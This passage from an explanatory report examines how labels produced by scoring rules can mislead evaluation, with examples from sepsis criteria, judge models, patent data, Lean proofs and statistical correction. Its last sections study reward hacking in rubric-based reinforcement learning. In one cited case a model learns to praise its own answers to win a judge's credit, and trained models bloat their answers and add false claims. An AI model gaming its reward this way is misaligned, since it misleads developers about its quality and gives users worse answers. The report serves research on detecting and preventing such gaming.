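When the defining features are known, one can check a deletion directly by training a model to predict the deleted columns from those that remain. If the model can predict bilirubin accurately from the other blood tests, deleting bilirubin has not removed the liver rule. If it cannot, that is weaker evidence that the rule is gone, since a better model might succeed.

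### Testing on labels made another way

A model that has learned only one labeling rule should do worse on labels from a different source. In the Mannheim data, the agreement between Sepsis-3 and the physicians' diagnoses was 0.34, on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. A model that just reproduced the Sepsis-3 labels would therefore match the physicians poorly, even if it did well on a test set labeled by Sepsis-3.

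What the model has learned about individual inputs can be more informative than the score. Hagmann and Riezler report that a model trained on physicians' diagnoses linked higher platelet counts to a greater risk of sepsis. SOFA gives points for low platelet counts, so a model that had copied the rule would have linked lower counts to greater risk. They note that other sepsis research supports the finding. At the least, the finding shows that the model learned something from the physicians that isn't in SOFA.

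A lower score on the new labels does not prove that the model copied a rule, because the new patients may be different, the equipment may have changed, or the new labels may be worse. A model that did copy a rule can still keep its score if both sets of labels share a source. For example, a model that learned to recognize orders for antibiotics and cultures would do well under either of the sepsis rules that start from those orders.

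### Cases where the rule and the phenomenon disagree

The most direct check is to test the model on cases the rule gets wrong. In the 1,000-patient example, a copy of the rule gets all 124 mislabeled patients wrong. If the better model's errors are independent of the rule's, it would be right about 54 of the 60 missed patients and 61 of the 64 falsely flagged ones, or 115 of the 124 (93%). Accuracy on all 1,000 patients separates the two models much less, with 94.0% for the better model and 87.6% for the copy.

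The test set needs ordinary cases as well as these 124, because a model that always gave the opposite of the rule's answer would get all 124 right and be wrong about everyone else.

Finding the 124 patients requires a reliable diagnosis for all 1,000. To reduce the number of diagnoses, one can apply two rules and have physicians review only the patients the rules label differently. One of the rules must be wrong about each of these patients. In the emergency-department study, the patients who had sepsis under Sepsis-3 but not under Adult Sepsis Event would be good candidates for review. This method misses patients whom both rules label incorrectly, and there may be many of them when the rules use the same orders.

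With text, researchers can write the cases themselves. Chen, Chen and colleagues (2026) did this in *A Judge Should Know What Changed* for judge models, language models that score text written by others. The judges assessed whether a scientific claim went further than its evidence. Some edits changed the claim, for instance from saying that a method "may improve performance in this basin" to saying that it improves performance in all basins. Other edits changed only the formatting, the level of formality or the order of clauses. A good judge should change its verdict after the first kind of edit and keep it after the second.

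Three people labeled all 478 edits without knowing which sentence in each pair was the edited one. The researchers kept only the edits that most of the readers understood as intended, which left 246 of the 288 meant to change the claim and 96 of the 190 meant to leave it alone. Edits that left the claim alone were hard to write. In an early batch, the program that generated them added phrases such as "as is well known", and for 67% of those edits, most readers thought the claim had changed.

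Seven judge models kept their verdict after 94.5% of the harmless edits but changed it after only 31.9% of the edits that altered the claim. The best judge detected 56% of the altering edits. Judges did worst on edits that removed a cautious word such as "may", detecting 21% of them, and detected 44.5% of edits that introduced a stronger quantifier such as "all".

These percentages depend partly on the choice of cut-off. The researchers had each judge give a graded score and set the cut-off so that the judge's verdict stayed the same on at least 90% of harmless edits. A more sensitive cut-off would catch more real changes but also react to more harmless ones. The judges may also have detected some changes too small to alter a coarse grade. Even so, these judges would have looked excellent on a test with only harmless edits, which a program that gives every text the same score would pass perfectly.

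### Could the labels expose a bad judge?

Developers usually check a judge model by how often it agrees with an existing set of labels. Chen and colleagues propose measuring first whether the labels could reveal a judge that ignores the quality in question. They call this validation power:

validation power = human agreement with the labels − best agreement without seeing the quality.

The second term comes from deliberately limited predictors. One uses only a text's length, another uses only surface features such as punctuation, formatting and the number of cautious words, and a third tries to predict how the text was produced. Suppose people agree with the labels on 80% of cases and the length predictor agrees on 78%. Validation power is then 2 percentage points, and a judge's agreement on 79% of cases is almost no evidence that it can recognize quality.

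The result depends on how the predictor sees the texts. Many benchmarks show two answers to the same question and ask which is better. Length may say little about a single answer but a lot about which of two answers the label favors. Chen and colleagues therefore define validation power separately for single texts and for pairs. For four public benchmarks and one dataset whose labels followed directly from how its texts were produced, surface features alone gave these results on pairs, where chance is 50%:

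| Dataset | Source of the labels | Correct from surface features |
|---|---|---|
| RM-Bench | Each answer's assigned role in its pair | 54.7% |
| RewardBench | Each answer's assigned role in its pair | 62.4% |
| RewardBench 2 | Each answer's assigned role in its pair | 62.4% |
| MT-Bench | Human votes | 67.4% |
| Dataset labeled by production method | Each answer's assigned role in its pair | 99.6% |

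In the last dataset, a judge could score almost perfectly without assessing the claims. RewardBench was designed to stop judges from gaining by preferring long answers, but a judge that always chooses the shorter answer is right on 59.7% of its pairs. RM-Bench, the least predictable of the five, deliberately includes every pair in three styles.

The labels may be right even when the figure in the table is high. People who voted in MT-Bench may have preferred longer answers for their length, or the longer answers may have been better, and Chen and colleagues can't tell which. The table also omits human agreement, so it gives only one of the two numbers needed for the subtraction. A judge that reached 90% on RewardBench would be using information these predictors missed, though that might be a subtler shortcut. Because the set of predictors is fixed, validation power is at best an upper limit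 on how much a dataset can reveal.

The researchers also tested whether predictors trained on one public dataset worked on another. Only 2 of 20 possible combinations had comparable labels, and in those, agreement beyond chance was 0.16 and 0.11, much lower than within a single dataset. Much of what the predictors had learned was therefore specific to one collection of texts, as with the Twitter bots.

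### A patent task that gave away its answers

The way researchers assemble a dataset's inputs can also reveal its labels. Spangher and colleagues built a task in which a model predicted whether a patent examiner had rejected a claim, the part of an application that states what the inventor wants to protect. The model received the claim and eight older documents. For a rejected claim, these were the document the examiner had cited, called the gold reference, and seven others from the same technical field, but a claim that had not been rejected had no gold reference to include.

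A gold reference was present for 99.66% of the positive cases and none of the negative ones. Predicting from its presence alone gives an AUC of 0.5 + 0.9966/2, or 0.998. The gold reference was also last 86.6% of the time. A model could do well by checking whether one document, especially the last, stood out from the rest, without determining whether it described the same invention. The researchers withdrew the task from their results.

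The usual problem with rule-made labels is that the inputs determine the label, as they did in the sepsis data, but here the label determined some of the inputs. The additive-model test would detect this fault immediately if the data had a column recording whether a gold reference was present. That information was only implicit in the choice of documents, so finding it required knowing how the team had built each example.

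Another of the team's results could have raised suspicion. Examiners also reject claims for reasons unrelated to older documents, such as unclear wording. A text model separated these rejections from the negative cases about as well (AUC 0.835) as it did rejections based on older documents (0.840). A model that had learned to compare claims with earlier inventions should have done noticeably worse on the rejections where that comparison was irrelevant.

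The researchers say that a fair version of the task would have to shuffle the documents and leave out the examiner's citation. They also found a problem in a larger set of patent applications, where the task was to predict whether the office would grant a patent. An examiner's approval rate on other applications predicted the outcome with an AUC of 0.681, while simple models given the application reached at most 0.658. Shuffling documents would not fix this, because the label depends partly on who examined the application.

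## What does a high score show, and what further evidence is needed?

Whether copying a labeling rule is a fault depends on what the developers claim about their model. A model that copies the rule will satisfy a hospital that wants SOFA scores computed automatically, but not one that hopes to find septic patients whom the sepsis definition misses. Developers can make four claims, and each needs its own evidence.

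| Claim | Evidence it needs |
|---|---|
| The model agrees with the rule | Its score on new cases that the rule has labeled |
| It predicts the rule's verdict earlier, or from cheaper inputs | The same score, using only inputs available at that point, and a comparison with simple alternatives |
| It detects the phenomenon | Independent reference labels |
| Its use improves outcomes | A comparison of outcomes with and without the model |

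A high score on rule-made labels is direct evidence that the model agrees with the rule. It can also support a claim that the model predicts earlier or more cheaply, if the model beats the obvious alternative. The Hypotension Prediction Index did no better than an ordinary blood pressure alarm. For the Mexican models of physical function, the alternative was to predict from age and sex alone, which gave an AUC within 0.02 of the best model's.

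The score supports a claim that the model detects the phenomenon only if someone has measured how often the rule is wrong. Without that error rate, the score puts no useful limit on the model's true accuracy. Suppose a fraction e of the rule's yes/no labels are wrong and the model disagrees with a fraction d of the labels. The model is wrong when it agrees with a wrong label or disagrees with a right one, so its true error rate lies between |d − e| and d + e. In the 1,000-patient example, e was 12.4%, so a model that agrees with 95% of the labels is wrong about the illness in between 7.4% and 17.4% of patients. A model that agrees with every label is wrong in 12.4% of patients.

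Even a model that detects an illness accurately may not help patients, since its warnings may arrive after treatment has begun. A hospital could test whether the warnings help by switching them on in randomly chosen wards and comparing deaths or days in intensive care with those in the other wards. The rate of Sepsis-3 would be a poor outcome for this trial, because orders for antibiotics and cultures count as "suspected infection" under that rule. If the warnings prompted more of these orders, recorded sepsis could rise even while patients did better.

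### Rules that settle the question

The questionnaires and disease definitions in earlier sections only indicate the condition they are meant to detect. A toddler can score above 3 without being autistic. Other rules settle the question they are meant to answer, and the best example is Lean, a programming language for writing mathematical statements and their proofs. Its kernel, a small core program, checks every step. If the kernel accepts a proof, the formal statement follows from the axioms, barring a bug in the kernel. A model that learned only to pass the kernel's checks would still have to produce valid proofs.

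*Formal Conjectures* (2026), a collection of 7,559 mathematical statements written in Lean, uses this test. A solution counts only if the kernel accepts it and it relies on no axioms beyond Lean's three standard ones. This rules out proofs that use the keyword "sorry", which makes Lean accept a step without proof. The researchers also check for solutions that redefine something in the surrounding code, because such a change could let a model pass the kernel's check by proving a different statement.

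When Lean's kernel accepts a formal proof, the theorem is proved, but an informal argument that came with it may still be wrong. For *Optimal bounds for an Erdős problem on matching integers to distinct multiples* (2026), ChatGPT drafted a proof and Aristotle, an automated prover, turned it into Lean. The researchers later found that one step of the draft was wrong, which puzzled them because Lean had already accepted the formal proof. When they translated that proof back into ordinary language, they saw that Aristotle had replaced the faulty step with one that worked.

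The formal statement may still differ from what its writer intended. The maintainers of *Formal Conjectures* have fixed 291 statements that did. Some were mistranslated into Lean. Others came from informal texts that were wrong or left out a condition specialists take for granted. When automated provers seem to settle a problem in the collection, the cause is usually a faulty statement, so someone checks every result on an open conjecture by hand.

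Faults in a test set do not always inflate scores. An audit of 100 statements in a fixed test set found 14 that differed from their sources. Only the three that were weaker than intended could give a model undeserved credit. Of the others, seven were still valid problems at least as hard as the originals, and four were impossible to prove as written.

### A correct proof of a disputed question

The Navier–Stokes equations describe how fluids flow. One of the Clay Mathematics Institute's million-dollar problems is to determine whether they can "blow up", meaning that the flow becomes infinitely fast at some point. In September 2026 an AI system proved that they can, and OpenAI's *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* (2026) announced the result with a proof in Lean. The formal statement came, with only small technical changes, from *Formal Conjectures*, which already included it before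 the announcement.

The proof uses an external force acting on the fluid. The official problem, written in 2000, explicitly allows this, but according to Howlett's *Did OpenAI solve the wrong Navier-Stokes problem?*, most experts had been thinking of a fluid with no such force. Three mathematicians soon proved that OpenAI's method could not work without a highly contrived force. The mathematician Diego Córdoba defended the official version by arguing that every known fluid is subject to some force. Both sides could accept the proof as correct because their disagreement was about which question mattered.

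In November Levent Alpöge and Tristan Buckmaster settled the other question by proving, with heavy use of AI, that blowup also occurs without an external force. Like the earlier proof, theirs has a version in Lean. Tao (2026), in *Unforced Euler singularity, unforced Navier-Stokes singularity, and the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis*, reports this result and Alpöge's proof of the generalized Riemann hypothesis, which an internal AI model produced. That proof is enormous and exists only in Lean, and mathematicians are still working out its strategy.

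Mathematicians want that strategy as well as the verdict. The Clay Mathematics Institute's *Millennium Prize Problems Update* (2026) says that the principles behind its prize rules concern both correctness and the broad acceptance that comes from understanding. Lean verifies correctness but does not measure understanding, so a count of accepted proofs would be a poor measure of how much mathematicians have learned from them.

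### Software tests, medical criteria and graded essays

Failing a correctly written software test shows that a program has a fault, but passing shows only that the program is right on the inputs tested. A function that takes two 32-bit numbers has about 18 billion billion possible inputs, so a million tests leave almost all of them unchecked, and a program that stored the million expected answers would pass. A program is much less likely to pass this way if its developer has never seen the tests.

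Medical criteria are less conclusive because they can both miss patients who have a condition and flag patients who don't, as the sepsis rules probably did in Mannheim. Doctors can discover such errors by examining the patient again or waiting to see how the illness develops. Whether a label is wrong is therefore a fact about the patient, even when it takes work to establish.

Graded essays are at the far end. The usual check on a grade is another reader's judgment, and if the two readers value different things, there may be no measurement that could decide between them. A rubric, a weighted list of scoring criteria, makes grading more consistent by fixing some of those values in advance. An essay can still meet every criterion and be bad in a way the rubric's writers did not foresee.

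Correcting a judge model for favoring long answers can make it better or worse at finding the best ones, depending on the dataset. *When Can You Debias an LLM Judge?* (2026) reports that the correction helped on one dataset, where human labels did not reward length. On SummEval, a set of machine-written summaries, length correlated strongly with human quality scores (0.79), and the correction made the judge worse at finding the best summaries. On a third dataset, Nectar, the correction lowered the share of the two best answers that the judge found from 0.58 to 0.52. But Nectar's reference rankings came from GPT-4, which rewards detail, so this drop may reflect GPT-4's bias toward detail instead of the quality of the answers.

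### When the rule is the authority

The case for rule-made labels is strongest when the rule itself defines the correct answer. *Hybrid AI Patterns* (Handschuh, Wiegand and Raichle, 2026), a catalogue of ways to combine language models with programmed rules, uses the example of university admission. An applicant needs a recognized bachelor's degree and an advanced certificate in English. A program applies these requirements to invented applicants, labels each as admitted or not, and lists what is missing. It then grades a language model's answers against those labels, which are "as good as the rules and come with proofs".

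In this example, a model that reproduces the rule has learned everything about who qualifies. Whether the requirements pick good students is a separate question. The example consists of a design and one demonstration run, with no measurements yet. Handschuh and colleagues also list circular evaluation among their failure patterns, meaning labels that come from the model, prompt or developer under test, and they recommend rules as a remedy. This is sound advice when the rule officially decides the case, but it would not help with sepsis, where the rule itself is in doubt.

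A second defense is that some conditions have no agreed definition beyond their criteria. Physicians at another hospital might disagree with those in Mannheim about which patients have sepsis. A common standard at least lets researchers compare hospitals and recruit similar patients for trials. A model that applies the standard consistently is useful for both purposes, even to someone who disagrees with the standard.

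This defense is a better justification for calling the output "Sepsis-3" than for calling it "sepsis". Specialists have replaced the definition of sepsis before, and they could hardly have argued about which version was better if sepsis were just whatever met the current criteria. The physicians' sepsis labels also showed that the criteria may misclassify patients whose organs fail for some other reason. Some patients can't be classified with confidence because the boundary of sepsis is vague, but some classifications are still better than others.

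### Do shared labels inflate scores?

*Evaluation Sovereignty in Metadata-Driven Classification* (Vasquez, 2026) defines "evaluation sovereignty" as the degree to which a performance score is independent of the process that made the labels. Rule-made labels lack this independence. Evaluation sovereignty is low when the same process labels the training and test data. The study used records from the US Department of Energy's archive of scientific reports, where models assign broad subject categories and specific keywords based on a report's title and description. The archive's routine indexing supplied the training labels, and Vasquez relabeled 1,000 records by hand for an independent test. A third test used medical articles from PubMed, which has carefully curated subject labels. The table shows the approximate F1 scores from the study's summary.

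| Training labels | Test labels | Broad categories | Specific keywords |
|---|---|---|---|
| Archive's indexing | Archive's indexing | 0.64 | 0.54 |
| Archive's indexing | Vasquez's review | 0.37 | 0.03 |
| PubMed's curated labels | PubMed's curated labels | 0.95 | 0.83 |

The fall for broad categories is fairly good evidence that shared labels had raised the score. The two figures come from different kinds of model, but one simple kind of word-based model scored 0.61 on the archive's labels and 0.37 on the reviewer's. Some of the gap could be due to the reviewer's habits, since there was only one reviewer and no check of agreement with anyone else.

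The fall in F1 to 0.03 is much harder to interpret. The scoring counted only each model's 100 highest-ranked keywords on the archive's labels, but had no such limit on the reviewer's labels. Vasquez argues that this difference cannot explain the whole fall, but did not score both sets of labels in the same way. The model also still ranked the reviewer's keywords fairly well, scoring 0.58 on a measure where 1 is perfect, so it had evidently learned something about the subject of each report. A different cut-off might have recovered part of the lost F1.

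The PubMed score of 0.95 measures agreement with PubMed's indexers, because the training and test labels again came from one source. It does not show that the models would assign subjects correctly if they had better labels. Careful indexing makes the agreement more valuable, but the test labels are still not independent of the training labels. Scoring the archive's own labels against the reviewer's would be more informative. If those labels also reached only about 0.37 for broad categories, the models would have done about as well as the labels they learned from.

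Researchers sometimes report the dependence. In a 2026 study of automated code review, human experts scored 15 of the 54 test items, and a model calibrated on those scores labeled the other 39, or 72%. *LLM-as-a-Judge Is Not an Oracle*, which reports the study, acknowledges that for most of the test items, its agreement figures therefore measure agreement with that model.

### Can a benchmark redefine the ability it measures?

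Kalaitzidis (2026) argues more broadly, in *The Evaluation Trap*, that a successful benchmark changes what researchers mean by the ability it tests. Goodhart's law, which holds that a measure stops tracking its target once people optimize for it, assumes that the target itself doesn't change. In Kalaitzidis's account, researchers build systems that do well on the benchmark, treat those systems as examples of the ability, and then design the next benchmark around them. Eventually nobody notices the parts of the original idea that the tests left out.

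Kalaitzidis examines a proposal by Dupoux, LeCun and Malik for machines that learn autonomously, without engineers managing their training. The proposal includes two tests. One compares how many attempts a system and a person need to learn a new task, and the other measures how many hours of speech a system needs to reach a child's level of language. Kalaitzidis objects that both tests measure results, not how the system learned. A system could pass because vast earlier training had prepared it for the task, without adapting to anything new. Kalaitzidis suggests interrupting the feedback a system gets from its surroundings and checking whether its learning suffers, as it should if the system learns from that feedback.

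This objection is persuasive if the claim is about how a system learns. It matters less to someone who only wants a machine that picks up new tasks quickly, because the number of attempts measures that directly. The historical part of the argument, that benchmarks have changed researchers' ideas of intelligence or learning, rests on reasoning and on one proposal. Someone could test it by tracking how researchers defined an ability before and after a benchmark became popular. Kalaitzidis accepts that the method itself should be abandoned if ordinary benchmarks predict behavior in new conditions just as well.

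Measurements support the claim that shared labels can inflate a score, though the exact amount of inflation in the archive study is uncertain. The claim that benchmarks reshape the abilities they measure is still a hypothesis.

### Repairing a dataset

Excluding the features that define the label from the model's inputs suits screening, as in the Mexican study, but the labels still contain the scoring rule's mistakes. A better label, where one exists, avoids many of those mistakes, and the model can still use the excluded measurements. For example, geneticists can test variant predictors against laboratory assays without changing the predictors' inputs.

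For forecasts, developers can predict the measurements first and then apply the rule, as Staniek and colleagues propose. The forecast should include its uncertainty, so that doctors can see how likely a different score is. Suppose a model predicts a bilirubin level of 1.8 mg/dl for tomorrow, with a typical error of 0.3. The SOFA table gives a liver score of 1 for that level. But if the errors follow a bell curve, there is a 37% chance that the true value will be above 1.9, which would raise the score to at least 2 and could by itself meet the organ criterion for sepsis.

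Publishing the rule takes little effort and makes most other checks possible. The published version should be the program, including its exact thresholds, how it handles missing values, and which version of the definition it applies. Other researchers can then run the rule as a baseline, see which inputs it uses, and relabel the data when the definition changes. None of this was still possible for the steam-trap dataset, because its exact numerical rules had been lost.

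None of these steps shows how often the rule is wrong. Estimating the error rate requires independent reference labels, and a few hundred can be enough if the records are chosen at random. Reviewing only the cases where two rules disagree finds mistakes efficiently, but the share of mistakes among those cases will not match the share in the whole dataset.

### Correcting a rule with a small expert sample

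Suppose that a rule marks 30% of 10,000 records positive. Experts then check another 400 records, drawn at random from the same source. They find that the rule wrongly flagged 40 of them (10%) and missed 16 (4%). The rule's figure is therefore too high by about 6 percentage points, and the corrected rate is

30% − (10% − 4%) = 24%.

Angelopoulos, Bates and colleagues (2023), in *Prediction-Powered Inference*, show how to calculate the uncertainty of such an estimate. The method needs no assumptions about how the rule or model works. If f is the rule's answer (1 or 0) and Y is the expert's, the standard error, which is the typical size of the chance error in the estimate, is

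√[variance of (f − Y) / 400 + variance of f / 10,000].

The difference f − Y is 1 for a wrong flag, −1 for a miss and 0 otherwise, so its variance is 0.10 + 0.04 − 0.06² = 0.136. The variance of f is 0.30 × 0.70 = 0.21. The standard error is 0.019, or 1.9 percentage points.

| Method | Estimated rate | Standard error (points) |
|---|---|---|
| Rule alone, 10,000 records | 30% | 0.5 |
| Experts alone, 400 records | 24% | 2.1 |
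| Both, with the full correction | 24% | 1.9 |
| Both, with the best weight | 24% | 1.6 |

The rule alone has the smallest standard error, but its estimate is off by about 6 points. Adding its 10,000 answers to the experts' 400 helps only slightly, because almost all the remaining uncertainty comes from the expert sample. The combined estimate's standard error would stay above 1.8 points even with unlimited records from the rule, but would fall to about 1.0 with 1,600 expert checks instead of 400.

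The large set corrects for an unlucky sample. If the rule happened to flag 33% of the experts' 400 records, with the same error rates as before, the experts' labels alone would give an estimated rate of 27%. The combined method would still give 24%, because the rule flags 30% of the large set.

A bad enough rule can make the combined estimate worse than the experts' sample alone. If the rule wrongly flagged 15% of records and missed 9%, the corrected rate would still be 24%, but its standard error would rise to 2.5 points. *PPI++* (2023) solves this by weighting the rule's answers from 0 (ignored) to 1 (fully applied). *Which Metrics Save the Most Human Annotation?* (2026) explains that the estimate stays unbiased for any weight fixed in advance. In the original example, the best weight is about 0.59, which makes the 400 expert checks as informative as about 680 would be without the rule.

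The same calculation can estimate how well a model detects the phenomenon. Suppose the model agrees with 95% of the rule's labels in the large set. In the expert sample, it repeats the rule's error on 12% of records, and on another 2% it gives the correct label where the rule is wrong. Its estimated accuracy is 95% − 12% + 2% = 85%, with a standard error of about 1.8 percentage points. *Statistically Reliable LLM-Based Ranking Evaluation via Prediction-Powered Inference* (2026) applies this approach to search results, using a small set of human labels to measure and remove a judge model's systematic error.

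The method corrects an average but doesn't change the individual labels, so a model trained on them will still learn the rule's mistakes. It also treats the experts' judgments as correct. If the experts make some of the same mistakes as the rule, those mistakes will remain in the corrected figure. Also, nobody should have used the 400 records to tune the rule, because it would then look more accurate on them than it is on other records.

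Estimates for small groups will still be imprecise. If a tenth of the patients have kidney disease, a random sample of 400 will include only about 40 of them, and with similar error rates the standard error for that group would be about 6 percentage points. *Augmenting Human Evaluation with LLM Judges* (2026) suggests collecting more human ratings where the automatic ones are least reliable. A hospital could oversample its kidney patients in this way if it gives each of them less weight when calculating the overall rate.

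## What happens when a scoring rule becomes a training reward?

Experts can check a sample of records to estimate how often a scoring rule is wrong on similar records. That estimate can become inaccurate once a model produces its own cases and training favors the ones the rule scores highly, as happens in reinforcement learning. The model writes several answers to a question, a scoring rule gives each answer a number, called the reward, and the training algorithm makes high-scoring answers more likely.

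A model trained on a scoring rule's labels repeats the rule's mistakes on the cases it receives, while a model trained with the rule as its reward can produce more of the cases that the rule gets wrong. Suppose that 1% of a chatbot's answers contain a phrase that earns undeserved marks, and that the rule scores the other 99% correctly. An audit before training would find the rule 99% accurate. If each round of training doubles the odds of an answer containing the phrase, then after ten rounds the odds rise from 1:99 to about 10:1, and 91% of the answers contain it.

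*Online Rubrics Elicitation from Pairwise Comparisons* (Rezaei, Vacareanu and colleagues, 2025) cites an experiment in which a model learned to praise its own answers with sentences such as "The following advice is the most relevant". The praise often led the judge model to mark the answer as relevant.

When a scoring rule becomes a training reward, training can raise a model's reward without improving what the reward stands for, or while making it worse. The usual term for this in machine learning is reward hacking. It is an example of Goodhart's law, named after the economist Charles Goodhart, who made a similar observation about British monetary policy in the 1970s.

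*Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes a judge model's score as a sum:

score = true quality + bias + noise.

Noise in the scores averages out over many answers. A bias that adds the same amount to every answer's score also does no harm, because it doesn't change which answer scores higher. But a bias that favors some answers over others is dangerous, because training can raise the score by producing more of the answers it favors.

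### Turning a rubric into a reward

Lean can check a proof and software tests can check a program, but neither can grade medical advice. For open-ended questions, developers often use a rubric. Each prompt (the user's question or request) comes with its own list of criteria, written by people or by a language model, and each criterion k has a weight w_k. A judge model reads the answer and sets s_k to 1 if the answer meets the criterion and 0 if not. The reward is the weighted share of criteria met:

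R = Σ w_k s_k / Σ w_k.

Suppose the prompt asks why Earth has seasons, and a model writes a short answer and a long one.

| Criterion | Weight | Short answer | Long answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Names the tilt of Earth's axis | 5 | Met | Met |
| Explains the angle of sunlight | 4 | Met | Met |
| Mentions the changing length of the day | 4 | Met | Met |
| Says that the hemispheres have opposite seasons | 4 | Met | Met |
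| Mentions the solstices | 3 | Not met | Met |
| Reward | | 17/20 = 0.85 | 20/20 = 1.00 |

Everything in the short answer is true. The long answer also falsely claims that Earth is closest to the Sun in July (it is closest in January) and that the axis tips the other way every six months. No criterion covers these claims, so the long answer scores higher and training makes answers like it more common.

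A sixth criterion, "makes no false statements", would put the short answer ahead if the criterion had a weight above 3 and the judge noticed the errors. Noticing errors is harder than noticing that an answer mentions the solstices.

In this example, the judge applies the rubric correctly, but the rubric is incomplete. A judge can also misapply a good rubric, for instance by crediting an answer for mentioning the solstices when it doesn't. The two failures need different fixes, and a study from May 2026 measured them separately.

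### Credit for things the answer does not contain

In *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026) trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, a small open language model, on 12,519 medical prompts and, in separate runs, on 19,806 science prompts. For each subject, they did one run with a weak judge, GPT-4o-mini, and one with a stronger judge, GPT-OSS-120B. A panel of three more capable models (GPT-5.4, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6) graded the same answers on the same rubrics, but its grades were not used in training. Any gap between the training judge's score and the panel's must therefore come from how the judges applied the criteria.

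Every 25 training steps, the researchers checked the criteria the training judge had just begun to credit. They counted the credit as incorrect only if all three panel members rejected it.

| | GPT-4o-mini | GPT-OSS-120B |
|---|---|---|
| Agreement with the panel's majority before training, medicine | 82.9% | 92.1% |
| Agreement with the panel's majority before training, science | 75.8% | 92.1% |
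| New awards that the panel rejected, medicine | 39%, rising to 65% | 15–21%, no upward trend |
| New awards that the panel rejected, science | 63%, rising to 75% | 19–28%, no upward trend |

With the weak judge, most of the apparent progress late in training was false. The panel's score on medical prompts rose from 0.25 to 0.38 and then fell to 0.36, while the training judge's score kept rising almost to the end. Models with 14 and 32 billion parameters had the same problem as the one with 7 billion, and their share of incorrect new awards in medicine also climbed by about 25 percentage points.

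Results were similar on a separate benchmark, HealthBench, which uses rubrics written by physicians, though another language model, GPT-4.1, did the grading. The score of the model trained with the weak judge rose from 0.214 before training to 0.293 at step 200, then fell to 0.277 by step 450. Training with the weak judge therefore improved the score overall, but continuing after step 200 lowered it. With the stronger judge, the score reached 0.319 and ended at 0.316.

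The researchers sorted 53,447 incorrect awards by cause. In 36%, the criterion had several parts and the answer met only some of them. In 35%, the judge credited something the answer only implied. In the remaining 29%, the answer was about the right topic or a related idea but did not make the required point. The weak judge made about seven times as many incorrect awards as the stronger one, but the three causes occurred in nearly the same proportions for both.

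Fan and Yoon (2026), in *MetaRubric*, tested whether credit depends on content. They took 1,000 answers that had earned credit for a criterion and had GPT-5.5 delete the text that met it. As judges, GPT-4o-mini still gave credit in 82.0% of cases and the newer GPT-5.4-mini in 69.8%. In one example, the rubric required the answer to ask where a patient lived. The answer said only that guidelines differ between regions, and the judge counted that as asking.

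One wrong score can change what the model learns from the other answers. The usual training algorithm, GRPO (group relative policy optimization), compares the scores of several answers to the same prompt and reinforces the answers that score above the group's average. Suppose four answers should score 0.8, 0.6, 0.4 and 0.4. The average is 0.55, so training reinforces the second answer. If the judge wrongly gives the last answer 0.8, the average rises to 0.65, so training discourages the second answer and reinforces the last.

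The panel in the May study could share some of these faults. Mahmoud and colleagues compared its members with medical and science experts on about 3,200 judgments per subject. Using F1 averaged over "met" and "not met", the panel members scored between 79 and 81, GPT-OSS-120B about 80, and GPT-4o-mini 76 in medicine and 75 in science. The panel was therefore no closer to the experts than GPT-OSS-120B, the stronger training judge. But the answers came from older GPT-4 models that had not been trained against any of these judges. A judge's accuracy on such answers may be a poor guide to its accuracy on answers from a model trained against it.

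Running a panel throughout training is expensive, so the researchers also devised a warning signal that needs no judge. They have the model write answers with the rubric in its instructions, then calculate how probable the same answers would be without the rubric. The two probabilities move closer together as the model learns to meet the criteria unprompted. With the weak judge, this progress stalled or reversed at about the time the panel's score peaked. Developers can use the signal to decide when to stop training, but it measures progress toward answers that follow the rubric, so it would not reveal what the rubric omits.

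### Rubrics that leave out what matters

To study omissions, Mahmoud and colleagues compared the medical model trained with the stronger judge against the original model on 500 prompts. The three panel models judged each pair of answers twice, once with the rubric and once without it. The trained model won on 85.8% of prompts with the rubric, but the original won on 78.4% without it. On 304 of the 432 prompts where neither method produced a tie, the trained model won with the rubric and lost without it.

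The judges without the rubric also rated the answers from 1 to 7 on several qualities:

| Quality | Original model | Trained model |
|---|---|---|
| Completeness | 4.56 | 5.63 |
| Factual correctness | 4.85 | 4.00 |
| Conciseness | 5.71 | 2.80 |
| Relevance | 5.91 | 4.82 |
| Safety | 5.76 | 5.61 |
| Overall | 4.91 | 3.89 |

The average answer had grown from 2,086 characters to 5,778, probably because 90.2% of the rubrics' weight rewarded an answer for containing something, such as a fact, a disclaimer or a style feature. Only 8.6% concerned errors or unwanted content. Training raised the share of "contains" criteria that the model met from 27.6% to 42.5%, while the share it met for errors and unwanted content fell from 51.6% to 49.6%. In the seasons example, a "no false statements" criterion with 8.6% of the total weight would have a weight of about 1.9, too little to stop the long answer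 from scoring higher.

The judges without a rubric also followed a rule. They were instructed to count false claims and to score a long list with several errors below a shorter, fully accurate answer. The scale for factual correctness also depended on the number of errors, so a longer answer could score lower than a shorter one with the same share of false claims. This matters because, in a sample of 200 prompts, answers that met more of the "contains" criteria had more false claims but not a higher share of false claims. A reader who wants thorough coverage might prefer some of the answers that the judges marked down, but no people compared the two models.

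Even so, the same three judge models reversed their preference when they judged without the rubric, so the rubric did not capture overall quality as they judged it. Training with a stronger judge reduced the fall in overall quality but did not eliminate it. On GPT-5.4's ratings, overall quality in medicine fell by 2.26 points with the weak training judge and 0.95 with the stronger one. In science, it fell by 1.65 and 0.31 points, respectively. Each configuration had only one training run, so chance could account for some of these differences.

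### Dropping criteria at random

Most tests of remedies also use a stronger language model to judge quality. Its verdicts are themselves labels made by a scoring rule, and a remedy that removes the weaker judge's mistakes may leave the mistakes both judges make.

Yang, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *Rubric Dropout*, remove a random part of each rubric at every training step. They score all answers to the same prompt on the same remaining criteria, so the rewards stay comparable. A trick that satisfies one criterion then raises the reward only when that criterion is kept, while an answer that is better in many ways nearly always scores well.

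The researchers trained models with 1.7 to 8 billion parameters, using GPT-4o-mini for the reward. Claude Sonnet 4.6 judged quality using physicians' rubrics from the HealthBench-Hard benchmark for medicine and rubrics from the ResearchQA benchmark for science. The table shows Claude's scores for the largest model.

| Training | Highest score | Average over steps 400–600 |
|---|---|---|
| Medicine, full rubric | 31.2% | 28.2% |
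| Medicine, about half the criteria dropped | 31.5% | 30.1% |
| Science, full rubric | 67.5% | 50.4% |
| Science, about half the criteria dropped | 69.8% | 57.4% |

Dropout mostly slowed the decline after the peak. In science, stopping ordinary training at its best point would have produced a better model (67.5%) than training for much longer with dropout (57.4%). Finding that point requires regular checks by the stronger judge, which costs about 20 times as much to run. Dropping more criteria is not always better. In medicine, removing 60% of them gave a slightly lower score late in training than removing none.

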